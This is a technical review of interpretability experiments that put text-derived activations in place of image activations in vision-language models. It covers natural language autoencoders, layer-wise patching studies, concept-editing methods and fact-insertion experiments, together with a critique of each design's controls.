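In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) put words into the image positions of PaliGemma-3B, which has 1,024 of them. They used 100 images and the question "How many objects are in the image?" For each image, they picked eight meaningful tokens from its caption and found the image vector most similar to each token's input embedding. They replaced those eight vectors with the embeddings and left the other image vectors unchanged.

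The replaced positions received more attention than before in early, middle and late layers. In the late layers, each got roughly 0.002 to 0.004 of the total, compared with 0.001 for an even split over about 1,000 positions. The researchers attribute the increase to what they call semantic density. They argue that image vectors arrive fully processed, while words need more processing in the early layers, so the model attends more to the words. They rule out a change in meaning as the cause because each embedding replaced the image vector most similar to it.

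That last step is weak because the image vector most similar to a word embedding may still have little in common with it. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors at the input resemble middle-layer text activations more than they resemble word embeddings. The increase could also come from the length or general direction of word embeddings rather than the words' meaning. Inserting eight unrelated words, or the same words after an offset and rescaling, would help separate these explanations.

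The study measured attention, not answers, so it doesn't show whether PaliGemma used the inserted words to count anything. But if text vectors attract more attention than the image vectors they replace, an inserted word in a replacement experiment may influence the answer more than the same content would in an ordinary run. Researchers who saw the answer preserved would then overestimate how much the model relies on such content when it has only the photo.

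### Training a conversion

Instead of choosing an offset or a matching rule by hand, an experimenter can train a network f on many pairs of images and captions. It receives all the caption's activations and produces a vector for every image position, with training to minimize

average of ‖h_i − f_i(t₁, …, t_n)‖²

This handles number, length, direction and position at once, but it loses the detail of individual images, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the vectors that position could have, given the caption. "Three white cups stand on a wooden table" fits photos with the cups in many different arrangements, so most positions would get a blend of cup, table and background that may not resemble any real image vector.

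A trained conversion can also add information. If photos of white cups on wooden tables usually show a kitchen, f will learn to add one even when the caption doesn't mention it. The more powerful f is, the less its success shows about the model under study, because a large enough network could turn captions into image vectors even if the two had nothing in common. An offset or a single matrix is a stricter test because it is less powerful.

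Research on image captioning deals with the same mismatch because text is much easier to collect than images with matching captions. Text-only caption training uses an image encoder and a text encoder that have already been trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A language model learns to write a caption from the text encoder's vector. At test time, it receives the image encoder's vector instead.

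The two vectors are similar but not the same, so the language model has to tolerate the difference. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, shift each text vector during training and adjust its spread as well. For each of the 1,024 dimensions,

e′ = (e − μ_T) × σ_I / σ_T + μ_I

where e is the text vector's value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation over many texts (T) or images (I). The texts and images can come from unrelated collections, so the method needs no pairs. It treats every dimension separately and can't correct a mismatch that involves several dimensions together, such as a rotation.

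They then add random noise to each vector, so the language model learns to produce the same caption for a neighborhood of vectors that ideally includes the image's vector. The noise also makes the model less precise. If the vectors for "three cups" and "four cups" lie within the same neighborhood, the model learns to ignore the difference between them.

The resulting system, TOMCap, wrote better captions than most earlier systems trained only on text, but remained well behind systems trained on real image-caption pairs. Its language model also received the captions of four similar images in its prompt, and these captions contributed more than any other component. TOMCap's results are therefore only modest evidence for the offset and the noise. Its setting is also easier than filling a VLM's image positions, because each image has only one vector and the encoders were trained to give matching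 images and captions similar vectors.

### Rebuilding activations from descriptions

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Anthropic's pairs of models that describe an activation and rebuild it from the description, include a trained conversion from text to activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the two parts work. The verbalizer receives an activation h where a word embedding would normally go and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes the description, and a final step converts its own activation r at the last token into an estimate of h:

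ĥ = A r + b

The matrix A and the offset b are learned. They are needed because the state of a model that has just read about a rabbit isn't the state of a model that is about to write "rabbit". To measure how close ĥ comes to h, the researchers report

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − mean activation‖²)

This score is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the mean activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. Preliminary training on text summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full procedure raised them to 0.6 to 0.8. The rebuilt vectors also affect the model's behavior. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one description, the resulting change in the rebuilt vector altered the model's rhyme about half the time.

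For an image experiment, someone could write a description for each position, rebuild the activations and insert them. This would take 576 descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, such as "left rim of the middle cup", and so would include far more about the layout than a caption does. The rebuilt vectors would also need rescaling. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the training reward as

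reward = −2 (1 − cos(h, ĥ))

which depends only on direction. They also tested whether the descriptions follow arithmetic on activations, using analogies in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the word that had been subtracted. Adding or subtracting an offset may therefore leave an activation's content readable, at least in text models.

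Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an accurate reconstruction doesn't make the description true. A description can identify an activation without saying what the activation does. In one of their examples, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second could then be false without lowering the reconstruction score, as long as its wording doesn't change the reconstructed activation.

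Their other example is a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates the role Texas plays in the computation. If both phrases led to the same vector, they would get the same reconstruction score. Researchers can test that role by intervening. When they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

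Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by removing them from descriptions. Removing true claims about the input text increased the reconstruction error most, followed by removing related but false claims. Removing unrelated false claims had the least effect. Šekrst and Geld argue that this result fits a score based on closeness as well as one that rewards truth, since a false claim about the right subject still points to roughly the right region. The results were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text, so it can't show whether claims about the model's reasoning are accurate.

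An NLA could still be useful for replacing image activations. If the model still answers "Three" with a rebuilt activation, the description and the reconstructor together supplied enough for the later layers to produce that answer, even if parts of the description were false. This doesn't show that the model represents the cups in the way the description says. The verbalizer and reconstructor are also trained together, which could give some wording a special meaning that only they share. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also mentions this possibility. Having a person write the descriptions, or paraphrasing them before reconstruction, would test for it.

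More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, reconstruction kept improving over 500 rounds, but after about 100 the descriptions became less likely to mention the method behind a math answer or reveal a book's period.

No published study seems to have used an NLA on a VLM's image positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on activations from text. But they have released versions for Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and both models accept images, so a first attempt wouldn't require training a new NLA. If image activations are too different from text activations, a learned adapter might help. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used adapters to pass activations from other text models to an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The similarity between original and rebuilt vectors was 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.87 for Qwen's own activations.

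The closest existing work on images is on an image generator. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turns random noise into a picture in 28 steps. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from activations partway through. A small network condenses roughly 1,024 image positions to 64 vectors and rescales each to the length of the vector it replaces. At step 6, this system answered more accurately than a VLM given a preview of the unfinished picture. Its accuracy was much lower with activations from a different picture, so it did use the content of the activations. But it has no reconstructor, so it can only convert image activations to text, and a replacement experiment needs to convert text to image activations.

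## Which positions and layers have to be replaced?

The result depends on where the image-like activations made from a caption are inserted, however good the conversion is. If they are inserted too late, the answer stays the same whatever they contain. For example, if an experimenter overwrites all 576 image positions for the photo of three cups after the last layer, no attention step remains to carry information from those positions to the one where the model produces its answer. The model outputs "Three" whether the new vectors came from a caption about three cups, a caption about a lake or a random number generator. Overwriting the positions a few layers earlier may have much the same result, because other positions have already copied the relevant information.

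### One answer, layer by layer

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sharma et al., 2026) traces when this copying happens in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. Each image is a strip of panels, and each panel shows a shape with a letter inside it. A typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with a colon, and the model produces the letter at that position.

They copied the activation at the colon, one layer at a time, into a recipient run from a donor run with a different strip and a different shape in the question. They built each pair of runs so that every kind of information the activation might contain would lead to a different letter. If the activation contained the donor's letter, the recipient would output that letter. If it contained only the location of the donor's panel, the recipient would output the letter at that location in its own strip.

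Up to layer 20, the recipient kept its own answer at least 99.6% of the time. From layer 23 to 29, it output the letter that its own strip had at the donor's location. From layer 30 on, it output the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. The location came from the word "star" in the question, where attention heads in layers 15 to 21 had matched it to a panel.

The team didn't overwrite all the image positions at once, but their results suggest what would happen if someone did so with a new strip that had the star in another panel and different letters throughout:

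- After layer 10, the model has yet to find the star, so it should output the letter in the new strip's star.
- After layer 23, it has already located the star in the original strip. It should look in that panel of the new strip and output a letter that is the wrong answer for both images.
- After layer 30, the letter is already at the colon, and the original answer should survive.

The middle case is the easiest to misread. A text-derived replacement inserted after layer 23 would only have to supply the right letter in the right panel, because the original image has already supplied the star's location. If the answer stayed the same, that would be partly because of the original image.

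### What the question's positions already contain

The same copying can spoil a test that overwrites every image position at every layer, if the question's activations still come from the photo. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured how much visual information those activations contain in three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (relations) and saying where an object is in the image (localization). Most of their results are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

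In one experiment, the donor and recipient runs had the same question but images with different answers. The team copied the activations at the image positions, the question positions or the last position, and computed

restoration = (P_patched − P_recipient) / (P_donor − P_recipient)

where each P is the probability of the donor's answer in that run. For relations, copying the image positions worked in the early layers and then stopped working. From the middle layers, copying the question positions worked instead, and later still the last position. For recognition, the image positions kept their effect throughout most of the network, and the question positions had none at any layer.

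In another experiment, the recipient run had an image of pure noise. At all layers, the team replaced its activations at the question positions with those from a run with the real image. This amounts to destroying the image positions and leaving the question positions intact. The table compares the two experiments. In both, the team patched the question positions at all layers.

| Task | Images | Answers that followed the question positions over a competing image | Accuracy over a noise image |
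|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 100% |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Localization | Natural | 89.9% | 95.8% |

The accuracies cover only questions the model had answered correctly with the real image, and the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers. The fixed set inflates its accuracy on synthetic localization. When the model could output any word, it answered "center" on 399 of 400 questions, although the correct direction always ranked highest among the four candidates.

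Even so, the question positions held enough information to answer most questions in all three tasks. If an experimenter replaced the activations at the image positions but kept those at the question positions, most answers would stay the same, and the experimenter could wrongly credit the replacement.

Other positions can also leak information. Salazar and colleagues did not patch special tokens, such as the markers around the image and the template that separates the user's turn from the model's. When they stopped the last position from attending to the question, accuracy on natural images fell by only about 1.5 points for relations and localization. They suggest that information may have reached the last position through the special tokens, though it may also have come directly from the image.

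The prompt also affects which positions matter. Recognition depended on the question positions when the prompt listed the possible answers, but not when it only asked for a single word. Rewording the question without changing the task did not have this effect.

### When two images compete

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, seem to have found the opposite. They showed models objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana, and asked them to name the color. They then copied activations from a run with an ordinary yellow banana and counted how often the answer flipped from "blue" to "yellow". In the nine models they patched, copying only the text positions flipped 0% to 2% of answers, and copying only the last position flipped 0% to 1%.

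The two results are compatible because the recipient runs differed. A noise image contains no competing answer, so the copy in the question positions determines the output. In the banana experiment, the image positions still represented a blue banana, and the model could take the color from there. This is consistent with Salazar and colleagues' own experiment with competing images, where the question positions determined 0% to 3.3% of the answers in recognition, the task most like naming a color. The banana result therefore shows that the model used the image positions for color when both sources were available. It doesn't show that the text positions lacked the information, and the results for relations suggest that the model wouldn't favor the image positions in the same way for questions about where things are.

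Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also copied every position at once, which flipped 60% to 84% of answers. They take this as evidence that the layer they chose plays a causal role, but the flip rate should be the same at any layer. Once every activation at a layer comes from the donor run, the remaining layers can only repeat that run, at least for the next token. The flip rate is therefore useful only as a ceiling for the other conditions.

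Copying only the image positions is more informative. The team patched each model at a layer chosen from its crossover. This is the depth at which the logit lens at the last position starts to rank the color in the image above the usual color. The table lists the models by average crossover depth, with the number of flips in 100 examples.

| Model | Crossover depth | Flips, all positions | Flips, image positions only |
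|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60 | 58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82 | 57 |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, 25 answers flipped only when the text positions were replaced along with the image positions. Replacing the image positions alone left enough information in the text positions to preserve those answers. The researchers attribute the difference between models to architecture, and note that it disappears in larger models. Patching depth explains the difference equally well, because the only two models with a clear shortfall also have the latest crossovers, and the larger versions of both have earlier ones. Patching each model at several depths would distinguish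 between the two explanations.

Another problem with the yellow banana as a donor is that a model would also default to "yellow" if the patch merely damaged its representation of the image. A green banana would be a better donor, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce "green".

### Short answers, long answers and fine print

The layer after which a replacement comes too late to be a useful test also depends on the answer the model has to produce. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) removes all the image positions after a chosen layer and continues with only the text positions. If accuracy holds up, it didn't depend on the image positions in the later layers, so replacing them there would also have preserved the answers.

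Using the same images for every task, they found that accuracy on single-token multiple-choice answers held up fairly well when the image positions were removed early. Accuracy fell more when the model had to give both the letter and the text of the option, partly because the scoring was stricter. Captions degraded most, and came close to the originals only when the image positions remained until late in the network. After early removal, the model's final answers were less accurate when it reasoned in writing first than when it answered directly.

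A likely reason is that a one-token answer requires the model to take information from the image only once, while each new word of a caption may require different information. But Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that InternVL2-76B still mentioned much the same objects in its descriptions without the image positions after layer 40, about halfway through the network. Their score counted objects and ignored attributes, so it could have missed a loss of detail.

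Long answers also let information from the photo leak in, a problem that one-token answers largely avoid. Each newly generated word passes through all the layers, and at each one it attends to the vectors stored for the image positions. If the experimenter overwrote those positions after layer 15, the stored vectors for the earlier layers still come from the photo, and every new word can draw on them.

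Length isn't the only factor, though. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, removed the image positions from the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28, and tested it on benchmarks with mostly short answers. These are some of the scores:

| Image positions removed from | MMMU | POPE | CVBench (spatial) | ChartQA | TextVQA (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
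| No layers | 50.7 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Last 4 layers | 50.8 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Last 8 layers | 50.6 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 20.5 | 15.3 |
| Last 12 layers | 50.2 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 |

After layer 20, the model needed almost nothing more from the image positions to say whether an object was present (POPE), but it still needed them to read a chart (ChartQA). Replacing those positions at that depth would therefore be meaningless on POPE but could be a real test on ChartQA.

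The result also depends on what the experimenter overwrites at each position. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps at image positions with averages over many examples. Models still performed well when this was done in many early and late layers, but not in the middle layers (roughly 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B). The vectors from the encoder were still in place in the early layers, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without the image there. To remove the image, the experimenter has to overwrite the whole activation.

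### Checking a layer with a mismatched donor

A layer can therefore be tested only if inserting activations from a mismatched donor there changes the answer. If activations from a photo of five cups leave the answer at "Three", activations from a caption about three cups would probably leave it at "Three" too, whatever they contain.

Suppose an experimenter tries replacing activations after two layers, using 100 questions (the numbers are invented). After layer 8, activations from the correct caption preserve 80 answers, and activations from a mismatched caption preserve 15. After layer 26, they preserve 99 and 98. The caption's content makes a difference of 65 answers at layer 8 but only one at layer 26, even though replacement at layer 26 preserves more answers.

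The answer should change to the donor's answer, not just to a different one. In the star example, overwriting the image positions after layer 23 would produce a new letter that depends on both images. A change to an unrelated answer may also mean that the replacement disrupted the model.

It helps to use two mismatched donors, one from another photo and one from another caption. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes the photo version, which overwrites one image's activations with another's at a single layer and lets the rest of the network run. These activations have the usual scale for image positions, so a change in the answer is unlikely to be a numerical accident. The results can then be read together:

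- If neither donor changes the answer, the replacement came too late, or the answer doesn't depend on those positions.
- If only the photo changes it, the model still uses the positions but not the text-derived activations, so a preserved answer must come from information left elsewhere.
- If both change it to the donor's answer, a preserved answer with the correct caption is informative.

Shi and colleagues ran a version of the photo test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They took pairs of images that differed in one respect and swapped the vectors that newly generated tokens attend to, one layer at a time. Answers to counting questions changed most often at layer 12 (87.4%), answers about an object's location at layer 18 (100%) and answers about printed text at layer 22 (92.8%). The counting figure includes any change in the number, so some of those changes may not have matched the donor. Their swap is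 narrower than overwriting an activation, because the layers after it still use the original image. The peaks are only a guide to where a replacement would work, but they show that a layer suitable for printed text may be far too late for counting. The check has to use the same questions, images and prompt format as the test.

Replacing activations at an earlier layer avoids many of these leaks, but it isn't always possible, because a VLM may not yet have formed a representation of the object that a text-derived activation could replace. The experimenter can instead stop the question's positions, and the special tokens after the image, from attending to the image positions until the replacement is in place, but this makes the run less like an ordinary one. In Qwen3-VL-4B, blocking this attention at every layer lowered the score on relations in natural images by 34.9 points, so the blocked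 model needs its own baseline.

### Models with cross-attention

In a cross-attention model, the experimenter has to replace the image vectors that the cross-attention layers use. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports that Llama-3.2-Vision has 8 such layers out of 40. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model joins features from several layers of the image encoder, projects them to the right length and supplies the result to these layers, which are spaced evenly through the network.

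The replacement has to cover all eight cross-attention layers, starting with the first, because replacing the image vectors at only one leaves the photo available at the other seven. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that successive cross-attention layers attend to much the same image vectors, so a detail lost at one layer may still reach the text positions at another. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, the component that contributed most to correct answers was the attention step in layer 3, one of the eight, so a replacement that starts halfway through the network may come after the most important step.

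*VISion On Request* (2026) notes that the image vectors stay the same throughout designs that use only cross-attention, so replacing them once, before the first cross-attention layer, is enough for all the cross-attention layers. But the replacement has to resemble the projected output of an image encoder, and an activation from layer 20 of a language model processing a caption has no natural counterpart in that output.

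## What have experiments with text-derived activations found?

No published study seems to have overwritten all of a VLM's image positions with activations from a full caption and then scored the answers. In smaller replacements, researchers have copied in a single vector that specified the task, exchanged one concept for another, supplied facts about a landmark, or put words in place of discarded video vectors. The text-derived material usually had the intended effect on the answer, but the model could still draw on much of the photo or video in every case.

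### Replacing the instruction

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) kept the image and replaced the instruction with an activation derived from text. They gave a VLM five written examples of a task, such as "Greece : Athens" for matching countries with their capitals. They saved one activation, at the separator between the last item and its answer, and copied it into the same layer and corresponding position of a run that contained only a picture. When the picture represented France, the model replied "France" without the copied activation and "Paris" with it.

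They call this activation a task vector. The table gives average accuracy on six such tasks.

| Model | Picture only | Written examples in the prompt | Copied task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 51% |

Always giving the most common answer among the examples would have scored 14%. The models did badly with written examples in the prompt, often because they described or repeated the input instead of following the pattern. Comparing the task vector with those prompts therefore makes it look better than it is. Idefics2 scored 43% when the examples in its prompt were pictures, which is a harder baseline. LLaVA's average also combines very different results. It named 31% of the capitals with the task vector and 2% with the prompt, but on animals' young and the flavors of foods the vector did no better than the most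 common answer.

Luo and colleagues also took the task vector from the text-only models that LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 were built on. Accuracy was 37% and 52%, respectively, slightly higher than with vectors from the VLMs themselves. So later layers of a VLM can use an activation from a model that has never processed an image. But the vector only specifies the task, and the VLM still has to identify France from the picture. When the researchers plotted the activations, the task vectors grouped by task whether the examples were words or pictures, unlike the activations at the examples themselves.

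Nikankin and colleagues found a similar division with a different method. They exchanged components of the network between the image and text versions of five tasks, and no activations passed from one run to the other. A component here is an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron, at a particular position. For each version of a task, they looked for a small set of components that could do the task almost alone. They tested a set by giving all the other components activations from a prompt with a different answer, and calculated

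faithfulness = (D_set − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. D_full comes from the intact model, D_set from a run with only the chosen components intact, and D_none from a run with no component intact. They kept the smallest set with a faithfulness above 80%.

The researchers then ran an image prompt with the text version's components at the question positions and the image version's components at the image positions and the last position. They also made the reverse exchange. Faithfulness stayed close to its original level when they exchanged components at the question positions or the last position, but fell to the level of randomly chosen components when they exchanged those at the data positions, which contain the picture or the text that replaces it.

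The sets overlapped little, by 12% on average at the question positions and 38% at the last position (corrected for chance). The model apparently has several groups of components that can process the question, but the components that matter for reading a list of objects can't replace the ones that matter for a picture of those objects. These results don't show whether the resulting activations are text-like, since different components can produce similar activations, and the exchange never put an activation from one version into the other.

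### Replacing one concept

A more direct test changes part of what the image positions represent. The post *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes adding a direction for "red", taken from a text-only Gemma model, to PaliGemma2-10B's image positions at layer 20:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction for "red", and α is the strength. The image was plain yellow-orange. The model still called it yellow-orange at a strength of about 25, but called it orange at 50 and red at 75. The text-derived direction seems to have blended with the color in the image, although this was a single demonstration with one color.

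The same post reports a much larger effect on counting. The team averaged the activations at number words in 20 sentences, such as "three" in "There are three apples", and subtracted the average at the other words. Adding the resulting vector to Idefics3-8B's activations raised its accuracy on CLEVR counting questions from 59.8% to 94.0%. But the vector was the same for every question, so it can't have contained the counts. It must have changed how the model used information from the image, or perhaps how it gave its answers. The team also used a small validation set to choose whether to add the vector at the image positions, the text positions or both, so the gain may not come from the image positions.

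*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* removes one concept and puts another in its place. Its tool for reading activations as words relies on attention heads that the model uses for printed text. To edit an image, the researchers run this tool backwards. They start from the output vector for a word and calculate which direction in an activation the heads would turn into that word. To replace an ant with an iPod, they change the activation a at every image position and layer to

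a′ = a − λv_ant + αλv_iPod, with λ = (a · v_ant) / ‖v_ant‖²

The number λ measures how much of the "ant" direction the activation contains. Where there is none, λ is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing, so the photo determines where the iPod goes.

After this edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a green plant stem. The reddish-brown color and the stem came from the photo of the ant. When the researchers replaced a tractor with a revolver, the wheels, license plate and driver remained, and Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car. In another description, a snowshoe hare became a "Snowshoe cucumber".

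The last example suggests that the model had represented the animal as more than "hare", and that the edit missed the rest. This would also help explain why the edits needed an α above 1. The examples use 4 or 5, so they add the new concept several times as strongly as the old one was present. With α at 10, descriptions also changed in ways unrelated to the two concepts. In a test on 256 photos, with a language model rating the descriptions, these edits worked better than edits that used the words' output vectors directly.

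The blog post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* describes similar exchanges in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It uses Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes to an activation affect the words a model later produces, averaged over many inputs. The lens gives one direction for "dog" and another for "cat", and the edit swaps how much of each is present in the activation. At α = 1, an exact exchange, the model was about equally likely to produce either word. It switched fully to "cat" when α was about 1.25 to 1.5.

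LLaVA then described a photo of a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots standing on grass. For a photo of a dog next to a cup, its description of the cup didn't change. When a parked car was replaced with a plane, LLaVA described a sky that wasn't in the photo and still mentioned a white car.

In the control, exchanging two words unrelated to the photo had no effect. This control is weak because an exchange can only move concepts that are already present, and neither of these was. Exchanging "dog" for a random direction of the same length would be a stronger test. The edit also covered the prompt's word positions, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the image positions.

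LLaVA could have separate text-like representations of the animal and its markings, since "spots" and "black and white" are words too. The edit would then have changed only the representation of the animal, so the surviving spots don't show that LLaVA keeps visual details in a form unlike text. Trying to turn the spots into stripes in the same way would help test this. If that failed while the exchange of dog and cat worked, the markings would be better candidates for a form that the word directions don't capture.

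*Through the LENS* (2026) offers some evidence that a single concept can have a shared form across images and text. It sorts activations into groups and shows examples from late layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B in which one group contains both image patches and words for the same concept. This makes it plausible to replace one object with a word, but a caption also has to convey number, position and the relations between objects.

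The LLaVA post also gives an extreme example of the bias toward "yes", which can keep an answer the same whatever the evidence. When asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 photos without a lamp, LLaVA answered yes every time. But the word "lamp" was much less prominent at the image positions than the words for objects that were present, with a median rank of 111 out of 32,000 words compared with 16. When the question offered a choice between a lamp and the object in the photo, LLaVA answered correctly 77 times out of 78.

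### Supplying facts about a landmark

Venhoff and colleagues inserted text-derived activations to correct VLMs' wrong answers. They started from a benchmark on which many VLMs answer factual questions less accurately when the subject appears in a photo than when it is mentioned in text. For example, a VLM is shown a photo of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country the glacier is in.

The researchers took photos from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write questions about each photo's subject without naming it. Each VLM first had to identify the subject, and the researchers discarded the question if it couldn't. They continued until each of 14 VLMs had 1,000 valid questions. They then compared each VLM's answers with those of the language model it was built from, which received the subject's name instead of the photo. Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse than their language models. The table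 shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the photo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

(GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no separate text-only original, so they presumably answered from the name themselves.)

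The researchers suspected that the LLaVA models recognized the glacier too late. In a language model, early feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a name at the positions of the name's tokens. If a VLM identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, those early layers have already run. The researchers therefore copied the early layers' outputs from the language model into the VLM. They tested each of the three LLaVA models in the table on 100 questions that the VLM had answered incorrectly and its language model correctly.

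They chose where to insert the outputs in four steps:

1. They ran the language model on the question with the name, and saved the feed-forward outputs at the name's tokens in several early layers.
2. They compared the two models' predictions for the next token. If the predictions differed, the goal was to raise the score of the language model's token and lower that of the VLM's token. If they were the same, the goal was to bring the VLM's probabilities closer to the language model's for the language model's ten likeliest tokens.
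3. For every possible starting position in the VLM's sequence, they estimated how far inserting the saved outputs there would move the VLM toward that goal.
4. They inserted the outputs at the position with the highest estimate, in all the chosen layers, and let the VLM generate its answer.

The estimate in the third step avoids a separate run for each position. For a starting position p, it is

s(p) = sum over layers of the average over name tokens i of g · (m_i − v_{p+i})

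where m_i is the language model's output at token i of the name, v_{p+i} is the output it would replace, and g is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change at that place on the goal.

On average, this corrected 35% of the wrong answers. Inserting the same outputs at a random position corrected 16%. A third method, back-patching, corrected 13%. It copies the VLM's own activations at the image positions from later layers into earlier ones, without using any text.

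The language model had answered all these questions correctly, so moving the VLM toward its prediction generally meant moving it toward the right answer. The search therefore used the target answer, and with at least 576 positions to choose from, it could find one where the insertion happened to favor "Argentina" for reasons unrelated to recalling facts about the glacier. The random placements did not use the answer, so the search can account for up to 19 of the 35 percentage points. Some of those 19 points may be legitimate, since a suitable position should work better than an unsuitable one.

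The inflation may also be smaller than one would expect from the procedure. The prompts specify answers in JSON, a structured format that starts with a bracket. If the search used the first token of the reply, both models would often have predicted the bracket, and the search target would have had little to do with Argentina. A better check would insert the outputs for a different landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, while keeping "Argentina" as the search target. If this corrected nearly as many answers, the search would account for most of the corrections.

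That check is also necessary for the 16% at random positions. Every answer in the test was wrong to begin with, so any disturbance could only raise the score or leave it at zero. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one for each model. Performance fell as the range widened, which supports their view that the early layers matter most.

The search covered the VLM's whole sequence, not just the image positions, so the best place for the outputs may sometimes have been in the question, such as at "entity" in "In which country is the entity located?". Inserting them there would be more like naming the glacier in the question than replacing part of the photo.

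This experiment supports the claim about later layers, since LLaVA's remaining layers could turn text-derived outputs into a correct answer. It also counts against the claim that these models' early layers produce text-like representations. If LLaVA had already computed the same outputs from the photo, inserting them would have changed nothing. The experiment can't show how many correct answers would stay correct after a replacement, because it included none that were correct beforehand. It also replaced only the feed-forward outputs at a few positions and left the rest of the photo's activations in place.

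### Replacing video with words

*Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger replacement, with the aim of speeding up models. It uses Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, sound and text. The method discards about 59% of the video vectors before they reach the language model, starting with those that resemble the rest of the scene or match the sound. It then adds the names of objects that a small detector has found in the frames. Each name becomes one vector, the average of its word embeddings, with a position code for the object's place in the frame. On average, the method removes 11,425 vectors per video and adds 65.

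The table gives accuracy for the version with 3 billion parameters on two benchmarks. All five conditions include the full soundtrack.

| Input | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 47.7% | 57.7% |
| Reduced video and object names | 47.8% | 58.3% |
| Reduced video only | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Reduced video and random vectors | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Reduced video and full captions | 43.8% | 54.5% |

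The random vectors, which had the same lengths as the object names but no meaning, didn't help. The content of the names therefore mattered, although the names added only about one percentage point. Adding them to the full video made almost no difference.

The names helped more after a cruder reduction. Discarding half of the video and sound vectors at random lowered accuracy to 44.1% on WorldSense and 53.1% on Daily-Omni. Adding the names raised it to 46.6% and 56.7%, which recovered 69% and 78% of the loss.

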